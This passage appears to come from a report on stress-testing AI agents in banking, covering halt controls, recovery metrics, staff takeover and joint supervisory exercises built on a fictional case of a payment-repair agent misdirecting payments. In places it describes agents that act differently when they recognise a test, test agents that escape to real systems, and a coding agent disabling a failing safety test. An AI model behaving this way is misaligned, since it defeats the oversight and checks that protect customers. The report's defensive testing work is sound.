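A supplier's update restarts the count of clean runs, just as it does for a live record. The bank should ask the supplier to keep the version unchanged, and it could run a small set of known cases every day to check for changes. Twenty such cases would have an 88% chance of revealing a new failure rate of 10%, but only an 18% chance if the rate were 1%.

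Finally, a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. A customer named "Test User 7" is an obvious clue. The model might then follow its instructions more carefully than usual, or take more risks because nothing seems real. Extra runs would only measure its behaviour in tests more precisely. Hsu and colleagues list the problem among their open questions. A bank can use realistic data and compare the test results with its live logs. If the agent never tries a forbidden action in tests but the payment system blocks one every week in live use, the bank should not rely on the tests.

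### Measuring the response

Staff will disagree about how an assumed-failure test went unless the organisers define each measure beforehand. The example results below come from an imagined test in which a script alters payment records at Marlbridge's rate, starting at 6 a.m.

| Measure | Starts | Stops | Example result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | First wrong action | A person recognises that the agent may be at fault | 4 hours 20 minutes |
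| Time to halt | Detection | The agent's last action takes effect | 1 hour, including 45 minutes before anyone gives the order |
| Actions completed after the halt order | The order | The agent's last action takes effect | 300 |
| Share of affected records found | Staff begin to search | Staff declare the search complete | 243 of 256 wrong records, or 95% |
| Time to a verified state | First wrong action | An independent check finds no remaining errors | Not reached; staff finish after 41 hours with 13 records still wrong |
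| Harm that the bank cannot reverse | First wrong action | A fixed date, such as 30 days later | 110 payments, worth £99,000 |

The time to detection ends only when a person understands the problem, because an alarm may go unread, as Knight Capital's 97 emails did. The organisers should also record when someone gave the halt order. In this example, a better stop button could save at most 15 minutes, while a clear rule about who may give the order could save up to 45.

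Staff could find all the wrong records by marking every record as wrong, so the organisers should also count the correct records that staff changed or blocked. After a real incident, nobody has a list of the wrong records, so a second team has to check a random sample. If it checks 300 of the 6,400 records the agent handled and finds no errors, up to 1% of the 6,400, or about 64, could still be wrong.

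No real money moves in a replica, so the organisers have to decide in advance which payments the bank would fail to recover. Hsu and colleagues rank an agent's actions by how hard they are to undo. They class an internal note as reversible, a message to a customer as hard to reverse, and a completed payment as irreversible. The bank might still persuade a recipient to return the money, so the organisers should state their assumption about recovery beside the result.

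*Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of public incidents involving coding agents, notes that low harm may reflect a strong safeguard later in the process rather than a safe action. If the agent tries to release £400,000 and the payment system blocks it, the bank loses nothing, but the attempt still reveals a serious problem with the agent. Tests should therefore count attempted, blocked and completed actions separately.

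Hsu and colleagues would also score each measure separately and set minimum results before the test begins. Marlbridge might require staff to stop the agent within three hours and find at least 99% of the wrong records. In this example it would fail both, and its managers' handling of the press, however good, would not make up for that.

### Stopping an agent halfway through its work

A halt order may not take effect immediately. *Airlock* (2026) compares the stop controls in three common tools for building or connecting agents. A2A, a standard that lets agents pass tasks to one another, can cancel only one task at a time and does not guarantee that the cancellation will succeed. LangGraph can cancel many runs at once, although a tool call may already have started. CrewAI has no stop command, only limits on time and repetition. The bank can add a check before each CrewAI tool call, but some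 errors in that check let the call go ahead.

Revoking the agent's credentials may be quicker, but payments already sent will still arrive, so the test counts the actions completed after the order. The test should also include a case in which the safety check fails. FIN's *Operational resilience group publishes frontier AI guidance* (2026) reports that the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, a UK industry body, advises firms to design agents to "fail safely". For the held-payments agent, this could mean keeping payments on hold whenever a check fails, as long as urgent ones go straight to staff.

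When the agent stops, some of its cases will be half finished. It may have verified a payee without releasing the payment, or released a payment without closing the case. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* describes users who had to work out what had run, what the system had saved and what had reached an outside system. Sometimes the screen showed an error for a change that had succeeded. If a clerk resent a payment after such an error, the payee would get the money twice.

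Restarting carries the same risk. According to *Airlock*, replaying work from a saved point in LangGraph or CrewAI runs every later step again. If one of them released a payment, the replay could release it a second time unless the payment system detects the duplicate. The tools' own controls don't find everything that used a bad output, so the bank has to trace the effects itself.

*Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a research paper from Dubai's financial regulator, the DFSA, discusses completing unfinished work and reconciling outcomes as part of recovery. It sets no requirements. In a foreword, Bryan Zhang, whose Cambridge initiative worked on the paper, describes the goal as "trusted recovery", meaning that operations are restored with confidence in identities, systems, data and transaction records. By this standard, resuming payments would not be enough for Marlbridge to count as recovered.

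An exercise can freeze the script in the middle of several cases and have staff sort them into finished, never started and uncertain. For the uncertain cases, staff compare the agent's log with the bank's ledger and the payment network's confirmations. The organisers should include one case in which the log is wrong.

A smooth restart is weak evidence that recovery worked. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) warns that an agent's eventual success at its task can hide an error in the recovery. For example, the agent might clear Friday's queue without trouble while relying on one of the 13 payee records that staff missed on Thursday. The independent check should therefore examine the old records as well as the new work.

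### Whether staff can take over

Many recovery plans have staff do the agent's work by hand. Under Shelby's rule, this does not count as a control if the staff are missing or out of practice, and a firm that discovers such a gap should treat it as a resilience finding of the highest importance.

A simple calculation before the test can show whether there are enough staff to take over the agent's work. Suppose the agent clears 2,000 held payments a day and a person needs ten minutes for each. Staff would need about 333 hours to clear one day's payments, or 48 people working seven hours each. A team of five would clear 210 and leave 1,790 for the next day.

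If the numbers look feasible, the bank can switch the agent off for half a day and have the staff on the normal rota take over, with extra people ready to step in. The bank should count errors as well as cleared payments, since people who have not done a task for a year may do it quickly and badly. Hsu and colleagues suggest recording how long staff take to acknowledge the agent's request for help, how long they need to gain competent control, what information they receive, and what the agent does in the meantime.

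A firm may be able to fall back on fixed rules instead of manual work. Shelby gives the example of a machine-learning model that replaces a set of rules for monitoring transactions. The firm can't return to the rules if it has scrapped them, so Shelby suggests keeping a maintained set. A bank would have to test the old rules on recent payments, because fraud may have changed since the bank last used them.

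Where staff approve the agent's actions, the bank can test these reviewers by adding harmless but incorrect proposals to their queue and blocking any that they approve. If reviewers catch 30 of 40, their catch rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 59% to 87%. Hsu and colleagues also propose measuring how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. They call for safeguards against using the results to punish people. Reviewers who expect punishment might start rejecting everything, which would make the results useless and delay customers' payments.

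### Keeping the test under control

An elicitation test is designed to draw out misbehavior, and test agents at OpenAI and Anthropic have already reached real systems, so the bank should assume its agent will look for a way out of the replica. Before each series of runs, a simple program inside the replica can try to reach the internet, the live payment system and the supplier's other services. If any unexpected connection works, the test should not start.

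The agent's test credentials should not give access to any real system, and the customers and payees it deals with should be fictitious. A control that the agent cannot access should end each run after a set time or number of actions. Someone should watch the first runs as they happen, since a review afterward would be too late to prevent harm.

Another risk in tests that involve staff is that a real incident may begin and people may assume it is part of the script. The organisers need a phrase that means "this is real" and one person with the authority to stop everything. Before a live test, they should also agree what would end it early, such as one unexpected payment to a customer's account. Afterwards, they have to remove the test payees, hostile text and temporary credentials, any of which could cause a real failure later.

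### When to test again

An annual test would be out of date for much of the year if a supplier updates its model every few months. FIN reports that the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group's guidance, which mainly concerns cyber security, recommends moving from periodic assessment to continuous evaluation. In one example from Hsu and colleagues, test results expire after one month, or sooner if something material changes. In another, a new model version suspends the approval of a bank's payments agent until the bank retests the agent.

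The first five rows below adapt changes that Hsu and colleagues say would normally invalidate a result. The last two rows and the division between the two kinds of test are this report's own suggestions.

| Change | Elicitation test | Assumed-failure test |
|---|---|---|
| A new model, or new software around it | Repeat in full | Repeat if the agent works faster or the stop control has changed |
| A tool that allows more harmful actions | Repeat the tasks that could involve it | Repeat, because the agent can do more damage |
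| Removal of an important control | Repeat the tasks in which the control mattered | Repeat |
| A new route for passing work between agents | Add false and garbled messages | Repeat the tracing of affected records |
| Use for a new kind of work | Choose new tasks from that work | Check that staff can do the new work by hand |
| Fewer staff, or a new team | No need to repeat | Repeat the manual takeover |
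| A relevant incident at another firm | Add a task that imitates it | Repeat if the harm spread in an unfamiliar way |

Hsu and colleagues also do not specify which changes need a full retest and which need only a partial one. Ten minor edits to an agent's instructions may together alter its behaviour as much as a new model would, so a bank could limit the number of partial retests allowed before it must repeat the full test.

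After a real failure, the bank should also run new tests before the agent returns to work. It can recreate the failed case in the replica and run the repaired agent on it repeatedly. If the original agent failed in one of every 20 attempts, 20 clean runs would be weak evidence that the repair worked, because an unrepaired agent would pass all 20 about 36% of the time. Its chance of passing 60 runs in a row is about 5%. After 60 clean runs, the agent could restart with small payments, each approved by a person, while the bank runs the rest of its tests.

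## Supervisory and sector-wide exercises

A bank can retest its repaired agent alone, but it needs a joint exercise to find out what happens when the supplier has sent the same faulty update to three other banks. Financial authorities have run joint exercises for years, mostly about cyber-attacks, and an agent scenario could reuse parts of several of them.

### Altered payee data in 2022

The closest precedent is the Bank of England's 2022 cyber stress test. In its scenario, an attacker and a dishonest insider redirected retail payments by changing payee data at two firms. Breeden and Mackinnon describe a voluntary desktop exercise with no pass mark, to which the Bank planned to invite systemic and smaller firms. The Bank wanted to see how quickly firms could identify the kind of disruption they faced, and how financial stability might suffer if payments were late because firms could not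 trust their data.

An agent version of the scenario could keep the same damage but have a vendor's payment-repair agent cause it, by writing wrong account numbers with permissions it already has. The Bank let firms adapt the scenario to their own systems as long as it stayed equally severe. An agent exercise would need the same flexibility, because one bank's agent may be able to edit payee records while another's can only suggest edits.

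An agent version of the exercise would have to start earlier, though, while everything still looks normal. The Bank assumed that the disruption had already happened and did not examine how firms would detect it. This works for a confirmed attack, but recognising the fault may be the hardest part of an agent failure. At Marlbridge, the deadline for stopping the agent passed before anyone had clear evidence against it.

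Two of the findings would apply directly to misbehaving AI agents. Breeden and Mackinnon expected the firms that run payment and settlement systems to be important sources of clean data, and urged them to practise supplying it. In the Marlbridge case, the payment network might still hold the rejected version of each payment, which the agent could not edit. Breeden and Mackinnon also advised the industry to agree in advance who may make decisions when cross-industry groups cannot meet quickly enough. A vendor's overnight update could easily require such a decision.

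### A suspected attack on settlement in 2024

The Bank of England's next test covered wholesale finance. According to *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*, the Bank's overview of its testing programme, providers and users of wholesale services modelled the effects of hypothetical disruptions, supplied data and discussed their responses in workshops. The cause in the scenario was a suspected cyber-attack affecting settlement, the step in which buyers and sellers exchange securities and money. The test traced the effects through financial losses, operational problems and loss of confidence.

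An agent exercise can usefully start with a suspected fault, because firms have to decide whether to stop a useful system before they have proof. The organisers could present the fault in three stages: the banks first suspect the agent, then confirm the fault, and finally learn that the vendor cannot restore the old version for several days. Recording each bank's decision at every stage would show which banks wait for certainty before acting.

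The Bank found that firms need to understand what disconnection involves so that they can keep suitable connections to market infrastructure. Firms may disconnect from a bank under attack because they fear the intruder will spread. A misbehaving agent does not usually infect other banks' systems, so cutting off its bank completely could delay thousands of correct payments for little benefit. Other banks could instead hold only the payments that the agent had repaired, if its bank can identify them. An exercise could test whether other banks distinguish a misbehaving agent from an intruder, and what evidence they would want before accepting repaired payments again.

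### Recovery at 109 banks

The European Central Bank (ECB) tested far more banks in 2024, 109 in total. In the scenario, each bank's preventive measures had failed and a cyber-attack had damaged the databases of its core systems. Every bank completed a questionnaire and submitted supporting documents. The ECB also required 28 of them to carry out an actual IT recovery, and supervisors visited those banks. It concluded that the banks had response and recovery frameworks but still had improvements to make.

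Supervisors could copy this two-level design. Every bank would report which agents can change customer records, who can stop them and how long that takes. A smaller group of banks would then stop an agent in a replica of their systems and find the records it had altered. The recovery task would differ from the ECB's, because restoring a backup would also erase the day's correct changes.

Practical exercises matter because banks may be overconfident. KPMG (2026) reports that over 90% of banking executives are confident of coping with a major AI disruption, but around half have run only one scenario test for it and more than a quarter have run none. KPMG sells advice on such matters, so it has an interest in the result, but a questionnaire alone would not show whether the executives are right.

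### From cloud outages to frontier AI

The Bank has since renamed its cyber stress tests Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Tests (CORSTs) and widened them beyond payments and settlement. It invites systemic firms in rotation, and participation remains voluntary. Unregulated companies can join as observers and advisers, which could allow AI vendors to take part.

The table combines the Bank's overview with Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), which describes the plans in the November *Financial Stability Report*.

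| Exercise | Timing | Published scope |
|---|---|---|
| CORST 2026 | Throughout 2026, with findings due in summer 2027 | Disruption at a cloud provider and other third parties |
| Sector simulation by the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group | October 2026 | Disruption at a global cloud provider |
| Authorities' exercise | December 2026 | Coordination during simultaneous incidents involving frontier AI |
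| CORST 2027 | 2027 | A frontier AI scenario, including how firms and the sector respond and restore services |
| Update to CBEST | In progress | Attackers' changing capabilities |

The Bank aligned its 2026 test with SIMEX26, this year's edition of the main sector exercise, which is almost certainly the October simulation. A real Google Cloud outage the same month made the premise hard to dispute. *Google Cloud outage causes disruption across UK banks* (King, 2026) lists customers of Barclays, Bank of Scotland, HSBC, Lloyds and Revolut among those reporting problems. When a cloud service fails, customers at every affected bank notice at about the same time, but a faulty agent update might produce only two or three complaints at each bank, and nobody would have a reason to connect them.

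CBEST is the UK's scheme for simulated attacks on financial firms' live systems. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* reports that CBEST tests found persistent weaknesses in patching and in identity controls, which determine who can use which systems. Weak identity controls would help a misbehaving agent as well as an intruder, so some CBEST findings apply to both. UK Finance, the banking trade body, says the Bank of England is considering AI scenarios for CBEST and for STAR-FS, a related scheme. But these tests imitate attackers, so they share the limits of a threat-led penetration test (TLPT).

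### Attackers or the firm's own agents

The published descriptions of these exercises cover outages and AI-enabled attacks, but none describes a firm's own agent exceeding its authority. The full scenario for 2027 is not public. The label "frontier AI" is broad enough to include such an agent, but most of the official material about the scenario suggests a focus on attackers.

In May, the FCA, the Bank and the Treasury warned in a joint statement of what advanced models could do "if used maliciously". The two AI scenarios that the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group published for firms, which Breeden described in her April letter, also involve attackers. Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026) reported that the three UK regulators issued non-binding practices in November that address how AI is shortening the time between the discovery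 of a software flaw and an attack.

The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* set out three ways frontier AI could affect cyber risk. In the best case, defenders fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. In the middle case, large firms cope but weaknesses at shared suppliers disrupt several firms at once. In the worst case, unfixed flaws pile up and a system-wide event becomes more likely. The Bank expects much faster patching in all three cases, with more errors and outages as a result.

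Supervisors could include agents in scenarios about patching. Andrew Bailey (2026), governor of the Bank of England, told the Treasury Committee in July that the volume of patching could become a systemic risk even without malicious use. In one such scenario, a bank's coding agent disables a failing safety test so that it can finish installing patches. This combines a patching failure with an agent failure and still fits the risk Bailey described.

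The FPC is clearly aware of the wider problem. In the November report, the Bank of England linked the difficulty of controlling agents to greater cyber and operational risks. Its staff are also studying agents in payments, including who authorised a payment, how to trace it, who is liable, and where the money comes from when a payment fails or is reversed. Those questions would make good exercise injects, but the published testing plans do not yet fully reflect the official concern about misbehaving agents.

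### European and international plans

The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, has one special feature on the effects of AI adoption and another on AI and cyber risk. In its foreword, the *Review* also warns about heavy reliance on a few suppliers. The ECB usually announces its supervisory stress tests separately from such analysis, so the *Review* does not show whether the ECB will run an exercise on AI agents.

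Article 49 of DORA lets the European supervisory authorities (for banking, insurance and markets) develop crisis exercises across financial sectors, although it refers to scenarios involving cyber-attacks. An exercise about a faulty vendor update might fit more easily into an ECB stress test, since the ECB itself chose the subject and method of its 2024 test.

An agent vendor may have customers in several countries, so the authorities also need to practise together. Without joint practice, if a faulty update reached banks in London, Frankfurt and Toronto overnight, three sets of supervisors might ask the vendor the same questions while its engineers were trying to fix it. The Bank of Canada's *G7 2026 Cross-Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026) describes a cyber exercise that the G7's Cyber Expert Group completed on 18 May. Bailey wrote that the group planned to expand its work on AI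 significantly.

### The argument over AI-specific stress tests

In January, Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the regulators of a "wait and see" approach in its report, *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026). The report followed an inquiry that received 84 written submissions, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). The MPs said that the Bank and the FCA must run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for "AI-driven market shocks", which Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026) described as shocks triggered by automated systems. The recommendation was therefore mainly about markets, not misdirected payments.

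Breeden replied on 1 April, rejecting the accusation but agreeing that stress tests and scenario analysis were valuable. She said the Bank would study AI's possible effects on the economy and markets, add AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests, and simulate trading agents, but she did not promise a separate AI stress test. By October, the Bank was considering a test of AI's effect on the financial sector, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). The plan for the 2027 CORST followed a month later.

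Breeden also defended rules that apply whatever technology a firm uses, because they can stay in place as models change and supervisors can still interpret them for AI. Her example was the Bank's 2023 principles on managing the risks of models, which cover any kind of model but deliberately include factors relevant to AI. She also noted that many respondents to a 2022 discussion paper saw no regulatory barriers to using AI safely. Firms have an interest in avoiding new rules, which weakens this evidence.

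On the same day, Breeden and Woods (2026) replied to ministers who were pressing the Bank in the opposite direction. The ministers had asked for a plan to enable safe AI innovation and for annual reports on how regulation had helped growth, and an AI-specific rulebook would have been hard to reconcile with those requests.

There are good reasons to keep rules neutral, but they don't rule out a specific exercise, because every scenario has to be about something. The Bank devoted its 2026 test to cloud providers, for example. Its existing exercises also leave gaps. A cloud outage tests backup systems and communication, but nobody has to decide whether to switch off a service that appears to work. The 2022 payments test covered wrong records, but firms were responding to an intruder rather than to a tool they depended on.

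Supervisors have a reason to run at least one exercise built around a misbehaving agent. The case for a separate annual programme is weaker, because it would need many of the same staff as the cloud and cyber tests. The 2027 CORST could meet much of the need if its scenario includes a firm's own agent misbehaving. If the Bank limits the scenario to attackers, neither the CORST nor the work on trading agents will cover that kind of failure.

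### Simulations of trading agents

The Bank studies herding mainly in a simulated market. It is working on Project Logos with the London centre of the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub, which develops technology for central banks. In the project, agents built on large language models act as portfolio managers, and central banks can observe their behaviour. Breeden said the aim is to find the conditions under which trading agents act alike and worsen market stress. Researchers may also test whether giving the agents different objectives reduces the problem.

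A simulation is a reasonable choice here because the July report found that trading firms mostly use more autonomous AI for research, coding and other lower-risk work, so a stress test of firms' fully autonomous traders would have few to examine. A simulation can also repeat the same market crash hundreds of times with different models, which is not possible with human participants.

Project Logos does not involve a bank's payment staff, so it would not show whether they can stop an agent or correct its records. Supervisors could borrow its method by running copies of a payments agent from several firms in one replica, before and after an update. The results would help them choose a realistic error rate for a joint exercise, but people would still need to take part in that exercise.

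### One update at four banks

Extending the Marlbridge case shows what a common scenario would involve. Suppose four banks use the same vendor's payment-repair agent, and Wednesday night's update reaches all of them. For simplicity, each bank has Marlbridge's figures, including 1,200 records an hour from 6 a.m. on Thursday, 60 staff to check them and a 24-hour limit.

The organisers should give each bank only its own evidence. All times below are on Thursday.

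| Time | Who receives the inject | Inject | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:30 a.m. | Each bank separately | The agent is repairing more payments than usual | Whether to investigate |
| 8:30 a.m. | Marlbridge | Two customers report missing payments | Whether to ask the vendor or other banks |
| 8:40 a.m. | The vendor | Two banks have opened support tickets, with different staff | Whether anyone connects them |
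| 9 a.m. | Marlbridge, if it has stopped its agent | Staff confirm one changed account number | Whether to warn the others on the strength of one case |
| Noon | The authorities | Two banks have reported problems with payments | Whether to call the sector together |
| 4 p.m. | All participants | Payroll files are due overnight | Which payments to send, hold or check first |

If Marlbridge stops its agent at 9 a.m. but the other three banks continue until noon, their agents will misdirect another 432 payments (three banks, three hours and 48 payments an hour). The warning at 9 a.m. could prevent this, but sharing a suspicion may also lead three banks to switch off agents that are working properly. The exercise can show whether staff know whom to call and whether lawyers let them name the vendor. One possible channel for warnings is the Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum, which the Bank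 launched in July for regulators, government bodies and firms with access to advanced models.

### Who plays the vendor

The vendor's engineers would give the most realistic answers about what they can see and how quickly they can restore an old version, but they may be tempted to make their product look good. A sensible arrangement is for them to answer technical questions while an independent organiser controls the scenario's facts and timing. If the vendor refuses to take part, a former employee or an engineer from another supplier could play its role, but the organisers should treat any restoration times that person gives as assumptions.

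The person playing the vendor should know only what a real vendor would know at each point. At 8:40 a.m., that might be two tickets describing different symptoms. Separate support staff could also give two banks conflicting advice, to test whether the banks compare the advice they receive.

Deciding the order of repairs is harder. Restoring the old version took four hours for Marlbridge. If the vendor has one team and starts at 9 a.m., it will finish the four banks at 1 p.m., 5 p.m., 9 p.m. and 1 a.m. on Friday. The vendor might begin with its largest customer, although a smaller bank with fewer staff could need help more urgently. The exercise should require participants from the authorities to find out whether they can influence that order, particularly if the Treasury has not designated the vendor as a critical third party.

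### When recovery plans compete for people

Each bank's recovery plan may look sound on its own but fail when other banks need the same people. If only Marlbridge has the fault and stops its agent after three hours, its staff have 1,200 hours of checking to do and it recovers at 23 hours, within the limit.

Now suppose half of the 3,600 checks require another affected bank to confirm who holds an account, and each confirmation takes that bank ten minutes. If the queries are spread evenly, every bank has 1,800 to answer, which adds 300 hours of work. Suppose also that each bank plans to bring in 15 people from the same staffing agency, which has only 20 available. Each bank then gets five and has 50 staff instead of 60.

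| Situation | Staff at each bank | Work at each bank | Recovery from first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Marlbridge has the fault | 60 | 1,200 hours | 23 hours |
| Four banks answer one another's queries | 60 | 1,500 hours | 28 hours |
| They also share the agency's 20 people | 50 | 1,500 hours | 33 hours |

A bank that would meet its 24-hour limit if it failed alone therefore misses it by nine hours when the others fail too, even though its own agent has done no extra damage. A test at a single bank would not reveal this. The figures are invented, but supervisors could replace them by asking each firm which agencies, contractors and other banks its plan relies on, then adding up the help each has promised.

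The shutdowns also create more work. Marlbridge planned to return newly rejected payments to customers while its staff checked the old ones. If all four banks do this, they return 4,800 payments an hour, or 38,400 between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. Customers will call to ask why, and some will resend the payments with the same mistakes.

Bailey wrote that the authorities were considering whether some systems need a "stand-in facility" to provide a minimum service. For payment repair, this could be a simple program that corrects only formatting errors. The old version of Marlbridge's agent repaired 82% of rejected payments by making only such corrections. If a simple program could do as well, the four banks would return about 860 payments an hour instead of 4,800. They could share one program, but a fault in it would affect all four.

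The organisers could later make the exercise harder by adding an unrelated problem. SIFMA, a US securities industry association, combined a hurricane, a cut transatlantic cable, an infrastructure outage and a cyber-attack in Quantum Dawn VIII, an exercise with nearly 1,000 participants. A single cause is probably better for a first agent exercise, because multiple causes would make the results hard to interpret.

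### The payments tolerance

The four banks also have to consider the FPC's end-of-day tolerance for critical payments across the whole system. After the 2022 test, the FPC amended that tolerance for cases where rushing to complete payments on time could damage financial stability more than completing them late, and for cases where firms cannot restore their services until a third party has recovered.

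The first amendment would support holding a payroll file that contains suspect account numbers if sending it could do more harm than delaying it. The second applies only partly to the vendor's slow repairs, because the banks cannot restore the agent without the vendor but can still stop it, check urgent payments by hand and send the ones they trust. The organisers should ask for evidence that the banks have tried these steps before accepting the vendor's delay as an explanation.

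A timing measure could also hide the original fault. If all four banks stop their agents at 9 a.m., they will have sent 576 payments to the wrong accounts, all on time and without any bank exceeding its own limit of 200. An exercise should count a payment as complete only when it reaches the intended person or business. Even if counted as failures, 576 ordinary payments would not threaten the financial system. The larger risk is that the shutdowns delay correct payments and that customers stop trusting the payments that do arrive.

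At 4 p.m., the banks therefore need to agree on which payments come first. Breeden and Mackinnon refer to an industry framework for defining critical payments in sterling. After the 2024 test, the FCA confirmed how its principle of treating customers fairly applies when firms prioritise payments that matter for financial stability. The exercise could include two linked urgent payments, such as a transfer from one bank that an employer needs before it can pay wages from another. If the banks set priorities separately, the first may hold the transfer while the second waits for it.

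### What to publish

Supervisors already publish results as common themes and leave out individual firms' details. Bailey told the Treasury Committee that some information about firms' preparedness and use of AI tools was supervisory and could not be made public. The results of an agent exercise need similar protection, because a list of which agents can change payee records, and how long staff take to notice the changes, would help a fraudster choose a target.

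The scenario itself can usually be public. The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group has published its AI attack scenarios, and the Bank's 2024 findings came with a method that other firms can use. For the four-bank exercise, the authorities could publish the timeline, assumptions and calculations so that firms outside the test could repeat it with their own figures. The authorities could also report that recovery took longer when banks needed the same staff.

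They should withhold the vendor's name, the exact conditions that trigger the fault, the agent's permissions and any weakness in a stop control until the affected firms have fixed the problems. With only four participants, removing the banks' names may not be enough, since readers could recognise the largest from its number of payments. Publishing a range for the whole group is safer than publishing four anonymous results.

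The vendor's other customers need more information than the public does. If the exercise reveals a real flaw, the vendor should confidentially give every firm that uses the agent enough detail to act. The organisers should agree this with the vendor before the exercise begins, because its lawyers may otherwise spend weeks deciding what it can disclose while firms continue to use the flawed agent.
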